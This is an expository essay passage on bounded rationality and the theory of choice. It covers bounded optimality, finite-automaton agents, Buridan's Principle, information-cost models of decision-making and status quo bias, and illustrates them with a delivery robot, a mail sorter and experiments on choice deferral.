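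I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, taking deliberation costs into account. Russell and Subramanian consider what this would mean for a chess program with a time limit. The program would have to examine the sequence of positions that leads to the best move, out of all the sequences it has time to examine. Finding that sequence may take much more work than playing chess in the ordinary way. They conclude that deciding what to think about is often harder than solving the original problem.

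A real machine can take only so many steps before the deadline, so it has to end this regress by carrying out some step without first comparing it with alternatives. For example, an engineer could work out in advance that calculating is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 2, and store that rule in the robot. The robot then only compares the cost with 2, without considering whether to make the comparison.

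An agent can also stop when it finds an option that is good enough. *Bounded Agency* (Millgram, 2019) describes this method, called *satisficing*, in which the agent sets a threshold and takes the first option that reaches it. With a threshold of 5, the delivery robot goes left if it considers left first. If it considers right first, it goes right, because the expected value of going right is exactly 5, and by luck it gets 10. Satisficing makes each decision quick, but something still has to set the threshold and the order in which the agent considers its options.

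### Choosing a program instead of an act

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking which program is best for a given machine, rather than which act or calculation is best. They call the agent that runs this program *bounded-optimal*.

Their definition starts from an *agent function*, which says what an agent does at each moment given everything it has perceived so far. Let E be the environments the agent might face, with a probability for each, and let V be the expected utility of what happens in them. A perfectly rational agent has the function f that makes

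V(f, E)

as large as possible among *all* agent functions. This ignores the time it takes to work out what to do. A bounded-optimal agent with machine M has the program l that makes

V(l, M, E)

as large as possible among the programs that M can run.

A function is *computable* if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is *feasible* on a machine only if some program gives the right output at the right moment. A chess program could in principle search to the end of the game and find the best move every time, but under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose. Only finitely many programs fit in a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must do best under tournament conditions. Some program can therefore always meet the standard of bounded optimality.

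Russell and Subramanian prove several results for machines that run simple decision procedures. Each procedure takes a known time and recommends an act of known average quality. If there is a fixed deadline, the bounded-optimal program runs the single best procedure that will finish in time. If there is no deadline but each unit of time reduces quality by a fixed amount, it runs the procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. This second result agrees with the earlier calculation for the delivery robot. "Go left at once" has quality 6 and takes almost no time, and "calculate, then take the better road" has quality 8, minus either 1 or 3 for the time it takes.

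An agent that doesn't know when its deadline will come can do better by running several procedures in a row. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a machine reads the addresses on letters and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose a quick procedure takes one second and is right 40 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes five seconds and is right 70 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a letter that neither procedure finishes in time is worth nothing.

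| Program | Chance of sorting the letter correctly |
|---|---|
| Quick reader only | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% |
| Slow reader only | 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% |
| Quick reader, then slow reader | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 48% |

With both readers, the machine has the quick answer ready after one second and replaces it with the better one if it is still running at six seconds. Both of these times are invented. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, the best sequence of readers did about 7 per cent better than the best single reader when letters arrived every ten seconds on average.

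Once we evaluate programs, we no longer need to say that the robot should have done something else at a particular junction. When calculating lowers the payoff by 3, a bounded-optimal robot goes left even at a junction where going right is worth 10. A program that just writes "right" would have done better at this junction, but worse on average across the junctions where the road on the right might be worth nothing. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the bet on primes. If we pick a program after seeing the number, the best program just prints the correct answer without working it out.

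Which program is bounded-optimal therefore depends on the choice of environments. If E contains only the junction where going right is worth 10, the bounded-optimal program always goes right, but if E contains many junctions, it may be the one that always goes left. The definition doesn't specify which environments to include, so an engineer and a critic can disagree about whether a robot is bounded-optimal even if they agree about everything it does.

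It is also unclear who is supposed to choose the program. Russell and Subramanian give the choice to the designer, because designers control programs but do not directly control individual acts. But a designer also has limited time, and searching through all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes is far harder than playing chess. Requiring her to search in the best possible way would start the regress again. Bounded optimality gives us a standard for judging her result, just as a map has a shortest route even if nobody has found it. The standard doesn't require that anybody chose the program, or that the program could have been different. Russell and Subramanian also show how a machine could come close to the standard by learning its decision procedures from experience.

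Millgram would object to applying this standard to people. He thinks that hardly anyone has preferences consistent enough to define a utility function, and that the list of things a person might do often has no definite end. If he is right, there may be no best program to compare a person with. An economist who gives a shopper a utility function is making an assumption about her, whereas a designer can choose one for a mail sorter.

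### Agents with very little memory

Limited memory also narrows an agent's options. A *finite automaton* works like the components in McCarthy's example, but it has a limited number of states and remembers only its present one. Halpern and colleagues review work by the economist Andrea Wilson, who used finite automata to model someone who has to make a single decision, such as a juror.

In Wilson's model, the world is either good or bad and never changes. The agent receives one signal per round, and some signals are more likely in a good world than in a bad one. In each round, there is a small chance that the agent must decide immediately. An agent with unlimited memory would count how often it had seen each signal. Wilson worked out the best that an automaton with N states can do when it usually receives many signals before deciding.

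The best automaton ignores all but two signals, the strongest one for each kind of world. Its states form a line from 0 to N − 1. It may move one step down when it gets the strongest signal for a good world, and one step up when it gets the strongest signal for a bad one. Like a person who has become convinced, it is very unlikely to move back once it reaches either end of the line.

Limited memory can make two agents disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose the world is bad and two automata each have five states, numbered 0 to 4. The first starts in state 1 and the second in state 2. The early signals happen to favour a good world, so the first moves to state 0 and the second to state 1. The later signals favour a bad world. The first automaton is stuck in state 0 and decides that the world is good, while the second moves up to state 4 and decides that it is bad. Psychologists find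 similar behaviour in people, who often give too much weight to early evidence. Wilson's result suggests that this can be the best use of a small memory, although it doesn't prove that people do it for that reason.

Halpern and colleagues consider a world that sometimes changes. In each round the agent chooses a safe act, which yields 0, or a risky one, which yields a gain if the world is good and a loss if it is bad. The agent isn't told what it has gained or lost, and gets a signal about the world only when it takes the risk. They propose a simple automaton. In state 0 it plays safe, but it occasionally moves to state 1 to explore. In every other state it takes the risk, and it may move to a higher state after a good signal and a lower one after a bad signal.

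In one test, the risky act paid 1 in a good world and −1 in a bad one, and the world changed about once in every 1,000 rounds. There were four signals, with these chances:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good world | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Bad world | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The automaton treated signal 1 as good and signal 4 as bad, and ignored the others. An agent that always knew the state of the world would earn 0.5 per round on average, because the world is good half the time. An agent that acted at random would earn 0. The automaton earned more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with only two. Halpern and colleagues also prove that if the world changes rarely enough, adding states can bring the automaton's average payoff as close as we like to that of the agent that always knows the state of the world.

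An automaton with five states can take the risky act in any round, so both acts are always available to it. But it can't follow the rule "take the risk only if I have seen more good signals than bad ones", because it can't count that far. As with "open the safe", no single decision would make it follow this rule. The rule isn't one of the programs it can run, so we can't fault the automaton for not using it.

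### Options that an agent never considers

An agent can also fail to choose an act because it never considers that act. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions help people who have limited time to deliberate, because once someone has settled on a plan, she can ignore options that conflict with it. Suppose the delivery robot has to turn left or right at each of ten junctions, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. If it has already settled the first six turns, it has only 2⁴ = 16 routes left to compare. Its motors could still drive it along any other route, but its program won't calculate the value of doing so.

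A plan saves effort only if the agent doesn't have to keep revising it. Bratman's planning agent, as Millgram describes it, keeps to its plan unless special circumstances make it reconsider. Following Candace Vogler, Millgram adds that this works well in a stable society but badly for someone so poor that small unexpected expenses keep upsetting her plans, or for someone living in a failed state. People in these situations might do better by responding to whatever is going well or badly at the moment. However, an agent that responds this way can become addicted to something that feels good.

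Even without a plan, people consider only a few of the things they could do. The psychologists Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman have argued that people by default consider acts that are both likely and generally valuable. This would often be a sensible way to save time, but it could lead them to overlook an unusual act that was best on a particular occasion.

An agent can't select which options to consider by comparing all of them, because it would have to consider them all first. The options have to come to mind through some process other than a choice among them. An engineer designs this process for a robot, while a shopper's may depend on her memory and habits.

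## What happens when no decision is reached

A bounded agent can run out of time before it settles on any of the options that came to mind. The delivery robot then stays where it is, because its motor controller responds to an empty output register exactly as it does to one that holds "stay". Someone who sees only that the robot isn't moving can't tell whether it decided to stay, failed to decide, or put the decision off.

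### Three ways to stand still

Suppose that three robots are standing at junctions after their deadlines have passed:

- The *refusing robot* has learned that both corridors are flooded. It values each of them at −2 and staying at 0, so it has written "stay" to its register.
- The *slow robot* has dry corridors, worth 6 and 10, but was still calculating when the motor controller read its register. The register was empty.
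- The *waiting robot* expects a message in a minute's time that will reveal whether going right is worth 10 or 0. It has written "wait", which leaves the motors off and reopens the choice when the message arrives. A late delivery costs it 1.

The refusing robot chooses the null action, while the slow robot ends up with its default. The waiting robot compares deciding now with deciding later. Going left now is worth 6. Waiting is worth 8 − 1 = 7, the same as calculating was when it reduced the payoff by 1, because the robot learns from the message what it would have learned by calculating.

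An economist who built a choice function from the robots' movements would enter "stay" for all three. She would be right to infer that the refusing robot prefers staying to either corridor. She would be badly wrong about the slow robot, which would have gone right if it had finished. To tell the robots apart, she could change their circumstances one at a time:

| Change | Refusing robot | Slow robot | Waiting robot |
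|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline comes ten seconds later | stays | turns right | waits |
| Each corridor is worth 5 more | turns | stays | waits |
| A late delivery costs 3 instead of 1 | stays | stays | turns left |

Ten more seconds are enough for the slow robot to finish, but not for the waiting robot's message to arrive. If each corridor is worth 5 more, even the flooded ones are better than staying, but this doesn't speed up the slow robot's processor. The waiting robot still does better to wait, for an expected 12 rather than 11 from going left. With the original corridor values, raising the penalty for lateness to 3 reduces the expected value of waiting to 5, so the waiting robot goes left for 6.

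These tests are less reliable with people, who may think faster or longer when more is at stake. Looking inside the machine isn't always conclusive either. Many programs write a provisional answer at the start and replace it when they find something better. Suppose the slow robot had begun by writing "stay" and had never compared staying with anything. Its register would still have held the same word as the refusing robot's, so the engineer also needs to know how the word got there.

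### Defaults that are not safe

An agent can still act when the register is empty. Some motor controllers repeat the last command until they receive a new one. If that command was "forward", a robot with such a controller would drive into the opposite wall while it was working out which way to turn. The program that searched for proofs about the $5 and $10 notes took the $5 by default when it had proved nothing useful. The default depends on the machinery around the deliberating program, and the program itself may contain no information about what that default is.

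Standing still can also be dangerous. In *Buridan's Principle* (2012), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes a driver at a railway crossing without a gate, deciding whether to cross before the train comes. Stopping in front of the tracks is safe, but a driver who starts to cross, hesitates and brakes may stop on them. Two aircraft on a collision course can't stop at all. A model that assumes an undecided agent does nothing, and that nothing happens to it as a result, leaves out these cases.

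### Buridan's ass

In the best-known story about indecision, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Philosophers named the story after Jean Buridan, who taught in fourteenth-century Paris. Lamport turns it into a theorem about physical devices. If a device has to give one of a limited number of answers, and its input can vary continuously, no time limit is long enough for it to answer every possible input.

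The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey starts at a position x from 0 to 1. Let Aₜ(x) be its position after t seconds. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. The main assumption is that Aₜ(x) depends continuously on x, so a small enough change in where the donkey starts makes only a small change in where it is at time t. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So from some starting point the donkey is exactly halfway between the bales at time t, and from all starting points close enough to that one, it is still somewhere between them. This holds for every t, so from some starting points the donkey is still between the bales after the time it takes to starve.

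A simple example shows why a donkey between two bales is very unlikely to starve from indecision. Suppose its distance from the midpoint doubles every second. If it starts a quarter of the way along the line between the bales, it reaches a bale after one second. Each time we halve its initial distance from the midpoint, it takes one second longer. After T seconds, the starting points that still leave it undecided cover a fraction 1/2ᵀ of the line. If we place the donkey at random, it has about one chance in a thousand of being undecided after ten seconds, and one in a billion after thirty.

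The same argument applies to the railway crossing. When the train comes, a driver who arrived early enough is on the far side, and one who arrived late enough is still on the near side. If the driver's position at that moment depends continuously on the arrival time, some arrival times put the car on the track.

Lamport argues that adding the rule "stay if undecided" doesn't solve the problem, because the driver must then decide whether he is undecided. Suppose a sensor gives a low voltage for "left" and a high one for "right", and an engineer adds a detector that should report "undecided" between 2 and 3 volts. The detector must then distinguish voltages just below 2 from those just above 2 within a fixed time. Near 2 volts it can get stuck between "left" and "undecided", just as the original device could get stuck between "left" and "right". The same problem arises near 3 volts, between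 "undecided" and "right". The proof applies to the whole device, including the detector, because it makes no assumption about how the device decides.

The delivery robot's program is digital, and most of its steps avoid the problem because it reads a bit in memory only after the bit's voltage has settled near 0 or 5 volts. But the motor controller reads the output register at the deadline, when the program may still be writing to it. A wire could then be at 2.5 volts, which some circuits will treat as a 0 and others as a 1. So even checking whether the register is empty requires a discrete decision about a continuous quantity.

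Computer designers call a device that answers such questions an *arbiter*. For years, many of them didn't believe that their circuits could produce anything between a 0 and a 1, and Lamport thinks some computers probably failed once or twice a week as a result. Designers now give the arbiter more time. With good circuits, the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially, as it does for the donkey. The chance never reaches zero, but a short delay makes this kind of failure much rarer than others.

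Another option is to avoid posing a discrete question. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can brake smoothly, and harder the more directly he is heading for it. He doesn't have to detect that he is undecided, and he never hits the tree, though he may sit in front of it for a while before going left or right. This works because a car stopped short of the tree can still reach either side by a continuous path that avoids the trunk. At the crossing, by contrast, every continuous path from the near side to the far side goes over the track. A robot that slows as its two best options come closer in value could likewise avoid hitting the wall between the corridors, but nobody could guarantee when it would set off.

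### Noise, ties and free will

Lamport argues that random disturbances don't guarantee that the donkey will eat. They only make it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose. If we put a ball down at random on a knife edge, a vibration is as likely to keep it there as to push it off. He also considers a quantum device that reads a computer's signal from the spin of an electron, which physicists always find to be either up or down. To get an answer by a deadline, an engineer must confine the electron to a limited region. Under the uncertainty principle, the electron could then have any speed, so it might move fast enough to pass between the two detectors. Lamport has no general proof that quantum devices can't avoid the problem, and no experiment could confirm continuity. The practical conclusion is that some decisions will take far longer than usual.

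Nobody knows how often this happens to people. In his note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper about how long people take to choose between two alternatives. Its theory predicted that the time would grow without limit as the alternatives became equal, and the data fitted perfectly. But the curve the paper drew through the data had a maximum, and the paper never mentioned that the theory predicted an infinite time.

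Philosophers are usually interested in the donkey because its reasons are equally balanced. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali had already told a similar story about a man with two equally tempting dates. As Champagne recounts in *Don't Be an Ass* (2015), al-Ghazali concluded that people must have a power to differentiate between two similar things. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call the use of this power *picking*, and reserve *choosing* for cases where the agent has a preference. Leibniz thought small, unnoticed perceptions always tip the balance. Champagne finds this reply gratuitous. He also objects that calling the man indifferent doesn't explain why he eats one date rather than the other.

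A robot needs no special power to choose between equal options. If both corridors were worth 6, the program could go left because the engineer put "left" first in its list, and this fully explains the choice. But a rule for ties helps only a program that can detect exactly when two values are equal. A circuit that compares two voltages must first settle whether they are close enough to count as a tie, so the same problem arises at the boundary between a tie and a difference.

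Buridan's Principle therefore describes a different problem from that of equal reasons, and neither problem depends on whether determinism is true. A deterministic program with settled digital inputs and a fixed number of steps always finishes on time, while a continuous device can fail to finish on time with or without chance. A libertarian could say that a free will isn't a continuous mechanism and so escapes the theorem, but would then have to explain why people also dither at changing traffic lights.

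### When leaving the default costs information

Some models treat the default as a starting point that an agent must use resources to leave. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) starts from p₀(a), the probability that the agent would take act a without deliberating. Deliberation changes this to p(a). The agent gains by making better acts more likely, but moving its probabilities away from p₀ uses resources.

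To measure the cost, they assume that it depends only on probabilities, that less likely events cost more to bring about, and that costs add up when the agent narrows things down in stages. Reaching an event of probability 1/4 in two steps of 1/2 must cost twice as much as one step. Only the logarithm behaves like this, so the cost of an event of probability q is −(1/β) log q for some number β. The agent's best probabilities are then the ones that maximise

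Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log [p(a) / p₀(a)], summed over all acts a.

The first sum is the expected utility and the second is the cost of leaving p₀. The solution is

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(β U(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(a) exp(β U(a)) over all acts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a probability of 0.98 of staying and 0.01 of taking each corridor. The payoffs are 0 for staying, 6 for left and 10 for right. At β = 0.5, the three terms in Z are 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, 0.01 × e³ = 0.20 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48. They add up to 2.66, so the robot stays with probability 0.98 / 2.66 = 0.37. Other values of β give very different behaviour:

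| β | Stay | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 95.6% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 7.5% | 55.7% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 97.8% |

At β = 0.5 the robot earns about 6.0 on average and loses about 4.1 to the penalty for leaving its default, which leaves 1.9 or a little more. If it went right every time, it would earn 10 but lose 9.2, leaving 0.8. A mixture that includes a good deal of standing still therefore scores better on this measure, even though going right is plainly the best act.

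β sets the exchange rate between payoff and changes in probability, which are measured in bits. At β = 0.5, each bit offsets about 1.4 units of the robot's payoff. As β grows, the robot comes closer to always taking the best act, and at β = 0 it follows p₀. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes the same limit as a maximum number of bits. A maximum of 2.9 bits gives the behaviour at β = 0.5, and going right for certain would take 6.6. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, assume that a single number can represent every kind of limit. This is convenient but crude, because a robot with a slow processor and one with little memory may fail at different junctions.

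The formula also predicts that doubling every payoff has the same effect on the robot's choices as doubling β. At β = 0.5, this would reduce its chance of staying from 37 per cent to under 1 per cent, whereas the slow robot would still not move.

### How an agent could follow the formula

Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure that produces exactly the required probabilities without the robot having to calculate Z or even list its options. The robot draws a proposed act at random from p₀ and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − 10)), where 10 is the highest payoff available. If it rejects the proposal, it draws again. It always accepts "right", but at β = 0.5 it accepts "stay" less than 1 per cent of the time. The average number of draws it needs rises with β, from about 3 at β = 0.1 to 56 at β = 0.5 and 98 at β = 1.

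This procedure has no upper limit on the number of draws, so a deadline can interrupt it. Suppose the robot has time for only 56 draws at β = 0.5. There is a 36 per cent chance that it will accept none of them, leaving its register empty, and it then stays. Including the times when it accepts "stay", it stands still about 60 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent without a deadline. The formula accounts for the staying that p₀ favours but not for the staying that follows a missed deadline, so a modeller who uses it for an agent with a deadline has to add the latter separately.

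Ortega and Braun give another interpretation, in which the agent draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number it has seen until it has to stop. Drawing more balls corresponds loosely to a higher β. If the urn holds the robot's payoffs in the proportions of p₀, then after 100 draws there is a 13 per cent chance that the highest number is 0 (staying) and a 23 per cent chance that it is 6 (going left). At a β of about 0.64, the formula also gives a 13 per cent chance of staying, but only a 6 per cent chance of going left.

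The urn example shows that an agent need not calculate how much effort its own thinking takes. It searches until something stops it. Ortega and colleagues point out that an observer may describe the result as a deliberate compromise between payoff and effort, although the agent was trying only to get the best payoff when its resources ran out. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats this as the main difference from Stuart Russell's approach, in which an agent reasons about what a calculation is worth. Leaving out this calculation avoids the regress of deciding how long to decide, but it also means that a good fit between the formula and someone's behaviour is no evidence that she weighed anything against the effort of thinking.

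The probabilities don't require a random agent either. Someone could apply a fixed rule to each junction and still turn right at 56 per cent of them. Icard notes more generally in *Resource Rationality* (2023) that the probabilities and utilities in such an assessment need not be the agent's own.

### Where the default probabilities come from

Almost everything in the robot's table depends on the 0.98. If p₀ were instead one third for each act, the robot would stay less than 1 per cent of the time at β = 0.5. A modeller who can choose p₀ freely can therefore explain nearly any amount of inaction.

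One source of p₀ is experience. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) treats p₀ as information the agent may have from earlier decisions. If the robot has stayed put at 98 of the last 100 junctions, 0.98 is a natural value. But p₀ would be the same whether the robot chose to stay, ran out of time, or had broken motors.

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the economists Matějka and McKay derive the starting probabilities instead of assuming them. Their agent doesn't know what its options are worth, but it can choose what to learn about them. Learning lowers its utility, and the loss grows with the amount of uncertainty the information removes. The agent's choices then follow a formula of the same shape, with 1/λ in place of β, where λ is the utility lost per unit of information. In their supplementary material (2014), the weights in place of p₀ are the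 agent's average probabilities of taking each act, over all the situations it expects to meet. The agent optimises these too.

This limits what the default can be. If the robot knew that every junction had payoffs of 0, 6 and 10, it would have nothing to learn and would always go right. It could have a weight of 0.98 on staying only if it expected staying to be a good choice at most junctions. If nothing distinguishes the options in advance, they all get the same weight, including doing nothing. Ortega and Braun's model, by contrast, penalises the robot for departing from its starting probabilities even if it has met the same junction a thousand times.

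The exact percentages, including the 37 per cent, depend on the logarithm used to measure information as well as on the robot's limits. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that other costs of information lead to other formulas.

### Empty choices and the status quo

An ordinary choice function C takes at least one option from every menu. Economists who study deferral often allow C to return the empty set, so that C({left, right}) = ∅ means the agent takes neither option. This differs from putting "stay" on the menu and having the agent pick it, because the modeller still has to add a default that specifies what happens instead.

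An agent's choice can be empty because she can't rank the options. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) drops the usual assumption that she can rank any two. Suppose a traveller cares about speed and comfort, and can take a fast, cramped train or a slow, comfortable one. She has no settled view of how much comfort an hour is worth. A condition called *partial dominance* allows her to take an option only if nothing on the menu beats it and it beats something else there. Neither train beats the other, so she takes neither. If the railway adds a third train, as cramped as the fast one but slower, the fast train now beats something. The comfortable train may still beat nothing, in which case she takes the fast one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, because an option that nobody wants draws people towards the one it resembles.

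The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported an experiment of this kind in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They asked groups of students to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players. The students could buy one or wait until they had learned more about the models:

| Offers | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, reduced to $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99 and a better Aiwa, reduced to $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
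| Sony at $99 and a worse Aiwa at its full price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding the good Aiwa made waiting more common. This couldn't have happened if each student had a fixed ranking of buying the Sony, buying the Aiwa and waiting, because a second offer could then only have drawn people away from waiting. Adding the poor Aiwa made waiting less common, presumably because it made the Sony look like a bargain. Partial dominance explains the contrast between the second and third rows, but it needs a separate rule for the first, where the Sony was the only offer. Students might also have had a good reason to wait, since someone with two attractive offers has more to gain by learning about them. Either way, "wait" was one of the answers on the form, so the students who chose it resemble the waiting robot, not the slow one.

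Other models add the current situation as an input. Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) generalises standard choice theory so that an agent may favour what she already has. A natural condition is that if she would give up her present option for y, she would also keep y if she already had it. The traveller satisfies this condition if she changes trains only for one that is at least as good in both speed and comfort and better in one of them. She then keeps whichever ticket she starts with, whether it is for the fast train or the comfortable one. Her choices look inconsistent if the economist doesn't record which ticket that was.

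The "status quo" may be an activity, such as staying on a train or repeating the last motor command, so a preference for it isn't always a preference for inaction. This preference can also have different causes. In *Self-Control Preferences and Status-Quo Bias*, Barokas (2021) models someone who keeps what she has because making an active choice would expose her to temptation, which takes effort to resist. She could behave the same way as someone who can't rank the options, or a robot with a high p₀ for staying.

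### Whether running out of time is a choice

On most accounts, the slow robot had options. Some signal in its register would have made it turn, which satisfies McCarthy's definition of "can". Nothing it had concluded ruled out either corridor, so both were open in Kapitan's and Pereboom's sense. The disagreement is about whether it *took* one of its options by standing still.

On the computational account, the slow robot didn't choose to stay. McCarthy's agent does whatever Choose returns, and the slow robot's comparison had returned nothing. An engineer can check this by changing the values in the robots' memory. If she sets the slow robot's value for going right to 20, or to −5, it still stands there at the deadline. If she changes the refusing robot's values from −2 to 20, it turns. The refusing robot stayed because of how its options compared, while the slow one stayed because its calculation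 took too long.

The answer is the same if options are commands or decisions. For Schwarz, "stay" is a command the robot can send, and an empty register contains no command. For Hedden, an agent's options are the decisions she can make, and here she made none. Koon's view is less clear, since leaving every muscle relaxed is presumably one of the combinations of movements he counts as options. Someone who freezes at a junction does what she would have done if she had chosen that combination, though she didn't bring it about by conscious control.

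List describes agents as reaching a point where several continuations are possible and choosing one. A person still hesitating when the train doors close had several possible continuations, and one of them happened, but she didn't choose it. List could say that the doors closed before she finished choosing, or that her hesitation was a series of small choices to keep thinking. The second answer is often true of people. Someone who compares restaurants until they have all closed chose to keep comparing, but not to go hungry. The second answer isn't true of the slow robot, whose program has no step for deciding whether to continue.

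If we read a choice function only as an input-output table, we don't need to ask whether staying by default counts as a choice. The table lists "stay" for this junction and deadline, which is all we need to predict the robot. The question matters when an economist uses the same entry to infer what the robot prefers. Bounded optimality shifts the question from the robot's action to its program. A program that misses one deadline in a thousand may be the best the machine can run, and an engineer who installs it knowing that an empty register means staying has, in a sense, chosen the default for the robot.

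Letting a deadline pass can also be a choice. Suppose a firm sends its employees a form about joining the pension scheme, and anyone who doesn't return it by Friday stays out. Anna leaves the form on her desk because she doesn't want to join and knows she needn't do anything. Ben leaves it there because he can't make up his mind. If the firm then announces that anyone who doesn't return the form will join, Anna sends it back with a "no", while Ben, still undecided on Friday, ends up in the scheme. Anna responds to the change because she had been using the default as one of her options.

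Ben may still deserve some criticism, for instance if he could have started earlier. But if his brain is a continuous mechanism of the kind Lamport describes, it would be unreasonable to demand that he never miss a deadline. We can ask him to leave enough time to make failure unlikely.

Sometimes even a full record of a machine's voltages wouldn't settle whether it had decided. Suppose the slow robot finishes its calculation at the last moment and is still writing "right" to the register when the motor controller reads it. The deadline arrives while the robot is in the middle of deciding, and one circuit reads the register as empty while another reads a command in it.
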